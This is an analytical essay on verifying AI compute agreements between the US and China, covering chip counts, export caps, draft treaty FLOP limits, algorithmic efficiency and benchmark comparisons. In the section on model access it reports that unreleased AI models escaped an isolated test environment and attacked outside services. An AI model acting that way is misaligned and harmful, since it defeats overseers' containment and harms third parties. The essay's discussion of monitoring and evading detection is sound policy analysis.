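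Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how this works at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Photographs showed workers clearing land in October 2023 and a finished building in February 2025. By June 2025, slight colour distortions in the images showed that fans on the building's cooling towers were turning, so the analysts concluded that it was operating. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood above it, so they did not count it until May. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could supply its computers with 170 megawatts by August.

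Converting megawatts into computing power requires knowing which chips are in use. Epoch AI assumes they are Huawei's 910B and 910C, partly on the basis of company statements, and estimates that 170 megawatts can run 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of over 15 million H100-equivalents using more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, 170 megawatts would run about 255,000. Even when satellite images give a good estimate of a site's power, its computing power can therefore remain uncertain by a factor of three.

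Capital spending figures are available even earlier because listed companies announce their plans. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. McGuire had reported a ratio of 7 to 1 and expected it to reach 9 to 1 by 2027.

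These spending totals have the same weakness as the CIA's dollar comparisons, because a dollar buys different amounts in the two countries. If the Americans spent everything on B300s and the Chinese spent everything on Ascend 950DTs, a 7.5 to 1 lead in spending would become a lead of about 25 to 1 in 4-bit arithmetic. The real ratio is smaller, since both groups also pay for land and buildings and the Chinese buy some American chips. Rented compute also distorts the totals. When ByteDance rents a cluster from Oracle, the cost of building it counts as American because it appears in Oracle's capital spending.

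New electricity supply is an early sign of new compute only where electricity is scarce. In the United States, power connections often determine when a data centre can open, so new connections are a good guide to new compute. In China, chips are scarcer than power, so an estimate based on power supply alone would probably be too high. Epoch AI, for example, assumes that only about 76 per cent of the rack space at Horinger is in use. For Chinese-made chips, the output of memory factories is likely to be a better early sign. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as new Chinese production lines open.

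## AI agreements: capping the total, registering chips or checking training runs

ChinaTalk estimates China's computing power at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to show whether China is keeping to an agreed total. Instead of limiting a rival's total directly, states can limit what they sell to it, keep a register of individual chips, or restrict companies' training runs. So far only the United States has put a limit on volume into force, through its own export rules rather than an agreement. Registers and limits on training runs exist only in researchers' proposals.

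### Half of American sales

Until January 2026 the US government normally refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and allows case-by-case decisions if the seller meets certain conditions. The bureau, which runs American export controls, measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit.

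One condition is that the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. The introduction to the rule gives the limit in shipments instead of TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model because every chip of that model has the same TPP.

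If American customers have received 1 million H200s, for example, up to 500,000 may go to China. If the American figure has reached 1.5 million by the next application, the ceiling rises to 750,000. The rule does not count chips that China gets from Huawei, through smuggling or by renting. It also treats each model separately, so a second qualifying model brings a second allowance. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. As American buyers move to newer models, the H200 ceiling should level off, and the newer chips that add most to the American lead are not counted.

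The bureau says the conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but a limit set as a percentage of sales cannot ensure this. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, estimated in The News' *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* that the rule would allow sales of about two million chips. An H200 has roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100, so these sales would raise China's total from ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 4.8 million. If the United States has 14.4 million, including the purchases that created the allowance, its total would fall from about five times China's to three times.

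The rule's great advantage is that nobody needs to know China's total to apply it. The seller reports its American shipments, and the bureau can check them against company records. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by The News, thought the cap would be hard to enforce because Chinese companies had already found ways to get restricted chips. His objection applies more to the rule's purpose than to its arithmetic, because smuggled chips do not appear in the sales being compared.

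Beijing has limited the trade more than Washington has. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The rule apparently remains in force, but its 50 per cent ceiling has probably not held back any sales yet, because even the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are well below Khan's two million.

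The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on rented chips sets a threshold for a single data centre or a group of linked ones. The bureau may license data centres above the threshold, so the rule does not cap the total that Chinese companies can rent. The rule counts chips by who uses them, so it covers computing power that the January rule leaves out.

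A cap on China's stock would have to cover all of its chips. If the cap were 4 million H100-equivalents, an outsider could not tell whether China was complying, because ChinaTalk's middle estimate is below that figure and its high estimate is above it. China would have to declare its chips and let others check the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found only two that would cap chip production. Their list of policies does not include a cap on a country's whole stock.

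### Registers and declared sites

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. One of the most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to its development.

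Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. It would then give the coalition's technical body a register with each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. The serial numbers would serve much the same purpose as New START's identifiers.

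Bringing chips into declared sites, which the treaty calls consolidation, does not have to change who owns them. A large data centre could stay where it is and be monitored there. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Having fewer sites would mean less work for inspectors and make it easier for other countries to disable the chips if a government broke the agreement.

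The inspectors' workload would depend largely on the size of cluster that countries have to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s each. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Both figures include data centres without AI chips. The IAEA monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities. An agency of similar size could probably visit the largest AI sites, but if the threshold for declaring clusters were 16 H100s, it would need far more inspectors or much more automatic monitoring.

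Checking that declared chips are present is fairly easy. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who check 500 serial numbers at random have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Because inspectors count whole chips, the result needs no allowance for measurement error.

A correct register may still be incomplete, as in Iraq before 1991. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and that governments could halt production at any factory where this was impossible.

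Existing chips are harder to find than new ones. Under the reasoning in MIRI's draft treaty, they still matter even though production is growing so fast that they will soon be a small share of the total. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not shrink when the rest of the world builds more. This reasoning is right for a treaty that limits training runs of a fixed size, but the absolute number would matter less for an agreement that only had to keep two countries' totals in a rough ratio.

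### The limits at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no report or approval. For a run between these limits, the developer would have to report it before starting, submit an estimate of its size, and let the technical body examine all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

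Companies have already completed training runs larger than the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these models had been released publicly, so a treaty could not withdraw them. It would instead ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further. The technical body could permit exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

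The treaty also accounts for arithmetic of different precision by counting either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the number actually performed, whichever is higher. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer who switched to 8-bit would reach the limit in about half the time.

The allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s follows from the FLOP limits. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second:

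10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

They would need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore exceed the monitoring limit in a week but would find it impractical to reach the ban threshold.

At a large declared site, by contrast, a chip count gives inspectors an upper limit on training, but they still have to establish what the chips were doing. In 90 days, 5,000 H100s working at the same rate perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the operator reports a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations, that accounts for only 1.3 per cent of what the site could have done. The site might have used the rest to answer users' questions with an existing model, which the treaty allows, or to train a new one.

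### How the training limit determines which sites matter

The four proposals that limit training set thresholds that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets its ban at 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10^27. At the speed assumed above, and ignoring the efficiency lost in large clusters, training would reach each ban in the following times.

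| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 2,000 years | 32 years | 4 months |

About 32,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, while 32 could reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, mainly with satellites, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. They add that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if a government concealed them. To enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, monitors would need to find sites roughly as large as those they can already find, at least without concealment, whereas a ban at 10^24 would require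 them to find clusters that fit in an ordinary building.

MIRI's researchers chose the lower limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers achieve more with the same computing power. They admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult. Their limit gives more protection if dangerous systems need little computing power, but it is much harder to verify. The treaty's ban on some AI research is meant to compensate for this by keeping the amount of computing needed from falling further.

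### Where the national total matters

Inspectors do not need a country's total to check a declared training run. They need the records and chips of one site. The total becomes important when they ask whether the register is complete. In principle they can use the same kind of balance as nuclear inspectors:

undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips registered

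Suppose intelligence agencies estimate that a country has acquired 3 million H100-equivalents, after subtracting exports and destroyed chips, with an error of 10 per cent either way. The country registers 2.9 million. The gap is 100,000, but the true number of undeclared chips could be anywhere from zero to 400,000. Even an error of 1 per cent would be 30,000 chips, about enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. A very good estimate of the total could therefore help to enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Ruling out 32 undeclared chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, would require an error of about one part in 100,000.

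The error in the total comes almost entirely from chips sold before tracking begins. Once monitors record every chip as it leaves the factory, they can count new chips exactly, and the remaining uncertainty will shrink as old chips wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the search for hidden chips as a task mainly for the start of an agreement, provided that monitors can track new chips reliably.

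The number of chips a country has also determines how quickly it could break out. MIRI's treaty would let countries keep their chips and run existing models on them. At the speed assumed above, a government that abandoned the treaty could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days with a million H100s, or in about four months with 100,000. According to the treaty's commentary, this may leave other countries too little time to respond, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments shut down the existing chips and the factories that make them. The treaty still lets countries keep the chips because people would lose too many useful services without them.

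A limit on training runs leaves much the same danger as a limit on mounted warheads when missiles have room for more. START addressed that danger by capping throw-weight. The AI equivalent would be a cap on a country's total computing power, which would give other countries more warning even if it did not control individual training runs. Monitoring such a cap could tolerate a larger error than searching for hidden clusters, because an extra 30,000 chips would hardly change the breakout time of a country that already had a million.

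### What each check can establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. According to the study, states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but many of the devices still need to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

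The table groups the layers with other methods from the eight proposals.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | None | In use |
| Electricity records | That a site draws heavy, steady power | Help from power companies | Records exist, but many other industries look similar |
| Tracking from the factory | How many new chips exist and where they go | Chipmakers' records and plants | Feasible, with no international system yet |
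| Register and site inspections | That declared chips are where they should be | Entry to data centres | Familiar from nuclear and missile treaties |
| Features built into chips | What a chip has run, or limits on what it can run | New or modified chips | In development |
| Attached monitoring devices | Whether activity matches the declared work | Equipment inside data centres | Largely untested |
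| Rerunning declared work | Whether a reported training run took place as described | Code, data and some chips | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That a hidden site or banned project may exist | Safe contact with staff | Familiar, but results are unpredictable |

The six layers give less assurance about hidden sites than about declared ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has an even chance of catching a violation and that the layers work independently. At a declared site, all six would miss a violation in one case out of 64. At an undeclared site, nobody has attached monitoring devices or checked the chips' built-in features, so only the three layers that depend on people remain. All three would miss a violation in one case out of eight, and they might also fail together in a country where staff are afraid to speak.

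If inspectors at a declared site cannot establish what the chips are doing, they can insist, as a last resort, that the operator switch them off. Confirming that a building has no power is much easier than interpreting the work of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this option when they judge that monitors could control declared sites with today's methods. Better devices would mainly let permitted work continue with fewer interruptions and inspections.

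MIRI's draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that chip monitoring features robust enough for competent states would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready in months. MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress since then, so they want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first. If countries already knew where their chips were, they might be able to add monitoring features to existing chips in another one or two years.

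Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their comparison considers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. It also does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what either would do after detecting a violation. The figure of 10,000 H100s for satellite detection comes from a single study using public sources, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

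### Objections and replies

Verification researchers answer the National Institute for Public Policy's "category error" objection by pointing out that training the largest models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Governments might still reject limits on a technology they expect to support their whole economy, and every registered chip would have civilian uses.

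Lamberth and Scharre's doubt about agreeing on a definition of AI also has a partial answer. MIRI's draft uses the speed of a cluster's chips to determine whether it needs monitoring, whatever the owner calls the work. But the draft also bans certain research, so it still has to describe that research. According to its commentary, its definition of AI may be too broad, and a new approach that needs few AI chips would make enforcement much harder.

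Protecting secrets is a more serious difficulty. To approve a training run, American and Chinese inspectors would have to see the code and data that companies guard most closely. The draft would let them examine this material only under supervision, with a record of what they viewed, and would forbid them to remove data or storage devices. But inspectors can remember what they read. MIRI's researchers accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but say that the danger from uncontrolled AI is worse. A government that doesn't share that view has little reason to accept that risk. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

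Critics also worry that chip registers and checks on researchers would give governments new means of repression. The draft treaty's response is that without an agreement, a few people might control a system far more powerful than any government. It suggests narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight as safeguards. These might restrain a democracy, but they offer less protection to people in a country whose government already monitors its researchers closely.

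The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned further talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump ruled out slowing American development and opposed sharing more with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The United States can enforce a limit on sales by itself, but a register or a limit on training runs would require China to let inspectors in.

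## AI capability: why the same computing power gives different results

Even if China registered every AI chip and let inspectors count them, the count would not show how capable its models were. Two developers can use the same number of operations (FLOP) to train models that differ greatly in capability, because one has better methods or better data. Methods also improve quickly, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. This is a problem for any limit set in FLOP, including the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty, and for any state that judges a rival by its chips.

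### How fast the methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If that amount falls from 9 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, efficiency has tripled. A country whose developers achieve this is in much the same position as one that kept its old methods and bought three times as many chips. Researchers therefore multiply compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the combined growth in spending, hardware and efficiency at about tenfold a year.

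Published estimates of the efficiency gain alone run from about 3 to 60 times a year, largely because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

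Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used practical tests instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the researchers compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. However, they had enough data on only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range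 is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes twelve levels of a widely used capability index and, for each level, fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record low compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year and a weighted average falls 57-fold. The lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some depend on only two or three models, so the average means little. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

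In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two unusually wasteful models had produced the result. The author removed them, which lowered the result from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

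Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and settles on a rough estimate of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | Pretraining compute for a fixed performance at predicting text |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Training compute for a fixed capability score, without distilled models |
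| Epoch AI | 10 | All training compute, including later stages (a best guess) |
| MIRI | 16–60 | Smallest training run that matches a capability already reached |

The catch-up rate is the most relevant to a treaty limit, because a government that violates the treaty can copy whatever the leaders have already shown to work. The lower rates are better for judging how far the leading companies could advance if their compute stopped growing.

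The word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading, since Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Some of the gain also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a developer restricted to small training runs would gain much less from new methods than the yearly rates imply. A limit on training would then stay effective for longer, but this conclusion is tentative because the experiments were so small.

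### What two years do to a fixed limit

Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. If efficiency triples each year, after two years a model of the same capability will need 9 times less compute, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still slightly over the limit. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will need 36 times less, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and anyone could train it within the limit. The last column below shows how long the training would then take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that owners can leave unregistered under the draft, at the speed assumed earlier.

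| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until it falls below 10^24 | Training time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | Never | 20 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months | 4 weeks |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months | 2 days |

To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, negotiators would have to lower it after two years to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower of the first two rates, or 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP at the faster. They would also have to find smaller and smaller clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip can eventually train a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than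 a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as training.

The figures in the table are based on research continuing at its present speed. A treaty that restricted research or the experiments behind it would slow the decline, though nobody knows by how much. The limit would therefore last only as long as the research restrictions did, and compliance with those is much harder to verify than a chip count.

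A developer can also get around a training limit by using more compute when the model runs, because longer reasoning can make a model more capable without further training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer who had to train with 10 to 100 times less compute could make up for it by using ten times as much compute on each answer. This would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but a government with one important question could afford it.

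### Training, experiments and everyday use

Developers use compute for experiments, the final training run, and inference. Limits in FLOP generally apply only to the final run, which uses a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending from press reports and the likely cost of training its released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this estimate with the spending that two smaller Chinese companies disclosed when they went public. The last column is the product of the two before it.

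| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because leaving out its Hailuo models would reduce it to about 12 per cent.

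The difference between a final training run and the work leading up to it became important with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had typically used about 100 times more training compute for each new numbered generation. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still outperformed it on many tasks.

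The explanation is post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers refine the model. New techniques that train models to reason before they answer let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI had not yet learned to use these techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, and it had little time to try because of competition.

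An observer who recorded only the size of OpenAI's flagship training runs would have seen a decline in 2025. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so the total effort behind GPT-5 was probably larger. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes, roughly triple the year before. Total compute spending therefore reflected the company's effort better than the size of its largest training run did. Both the training and spending figures are outside estimates, though, and total spending would not have revealed the change in method that made GPT-5 possible.

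A national total includes a lot of compute that is not used for advanced models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs systems such as those that recommend videos and advertisements. A government could move some of this compute to a military or research programme without buying more chips. The total is therefore more useful for estimating what a country could do in an emergency than what its best laboratory is doing now.

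### Copying through distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another, usually stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The developer benefits from data, experiments and failed training runs that somebody else paid for. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small model distilled from BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute that BERT had needed.

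Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That could help to explain why MiniMax spent proportionately less on experiments, although Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to establish the pattern. They also mention a report that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give it little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the internet. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which competes with both companies, asks the American government to act against distillation. It also acknowledges that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so followers still need some chips.

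Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates any FLOP limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a company uses 5 × 10^23 to train a model on answers from a foreign model that took 10^26. A rule that counts only the new run would allow the model, even though its abilities came from a run that used a hundred times the limit. A rule that adds the foreign model's compute would treat the new model as a violation, but inspectors would need to know where all the training data came from. Machine-written text carries no reliable label, and the foreign model may belong to a company outside the agreement.

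A state that wants to stay ahead of a rival faces the same problem. Its spending on AI contributes to the rival's progress, and restricting chip sales does not stop the rival from getting answers from the state's models. Tighter control of who can use the best models would help, but at some cost to the companies that sell access to them.

### Testing capability directly

If compute is an unreliable guide, a state could try to measure a rival's models instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

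score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant *α* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. Because many models take several of the same benchmarks, analysts can place models on one scale even when those models have no benchmark in common.

Gaps between scores can also mislead, because under the formula the same difference in capability produces a different gap depending on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose two models score 98 and 95 per cent on an easy benchmark, a gap of 3 points. On a harder one with the same *α*, where the better model scores 50 per cent, the other would score only 28, a gap of 22 points. This is one reason to be cautious about the 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance,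 Report Finds* (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Its earlier estimate of the gap between open and closed models was three months and about 7 points. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take nearly seven months to close, rather than four. The best score rises in jumps, which may account for some of the difference.

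How far open models lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on cyber skills and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may exaggerate the gap slightly, because testers often run open models through outside services that can degrade their performance.

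A single index also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on one that involves images. For a government worried about cyberattacks, a model's score on cyber tests is more useful than its average, just as a British planner could learn little about submarines from total tonnage.

An index could be most valuable as an alarm for a sudden acceleration, for example if AI systems began doing most AI research. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, which is fast enough to be useful. But when the rate had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, far more often than nuclear inspectors would accept. Such an alarm could justify collecting more information, but not accusing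 a rival.

### When the tests run out

Most capability benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models within a few years, and sometimes within months, as Ho and colleagues point out. Epoch AI reports that scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. When few models do well on a harder replacement, analysts have little evidence of how difficult it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty.

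Results also depend on the test set-up, which includes the instructions, the compute the model may use on each question and the software around the model (the scaffold). Ho and colleagues warn that these set-ups often differ from those in real products. Many of the scores in their data came from outside testers, who generally used different scaffolds for different models.

Someone comparing developers should test every model with the same set-up, which, like standard displacement for warships, makes comparison easier but does not show performance in real use. Someone assessing what a rival could do should look for the set-up that gets the most out of the rival's model. A foreign intelligence agency that tests the model with an ordinary scaffold could seriously underestimate it.

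The agency also needs access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. According to the Institute for Progress, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and attacked outside services before any customer could have tested the models' abilities. The institute warns that the gap between what companies use internally and what they release could grow if AI systems take over more AI research. The evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, while Epoch AI's data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

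Public scores therefore give a lower limit on what a rival can do. In peacetime, commercial competition keeps that limit fairly close to the rival's actual capability, because companies earn money only from models they release. The scores would be a poor guide to a secret government programme. Once such a programme has trained a model, nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. Barnett notes that the files for the best open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

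### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

The R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, opposes any binding AI agreement with China partly on these grounds. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The institute points out that the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a poor guide to the model's capability. It also thinks outsiders could not distinguish permitted research from forbidden research.

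The institute is right about parameters, but the main proposals would count chips and operations instead. Its point about research is stronger, because a fixed training limit soon weakens unless governments also restrict research. The institute is also right that no known unit of AI effort has a stable link to capability. Tonnage was far from perfect, but a ton of battleship did not become 9 or 36 times as useful in two years, and the 35,000-ton limit of 1922 still made sense in 1936. A limit on training might need revision every few months, and the parties would have to agree each time on how much methods had improved. Over two years, the difference between gains of 3 and 6 times a year grows to a factor of four, more than the factor of 2.7 between the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute.

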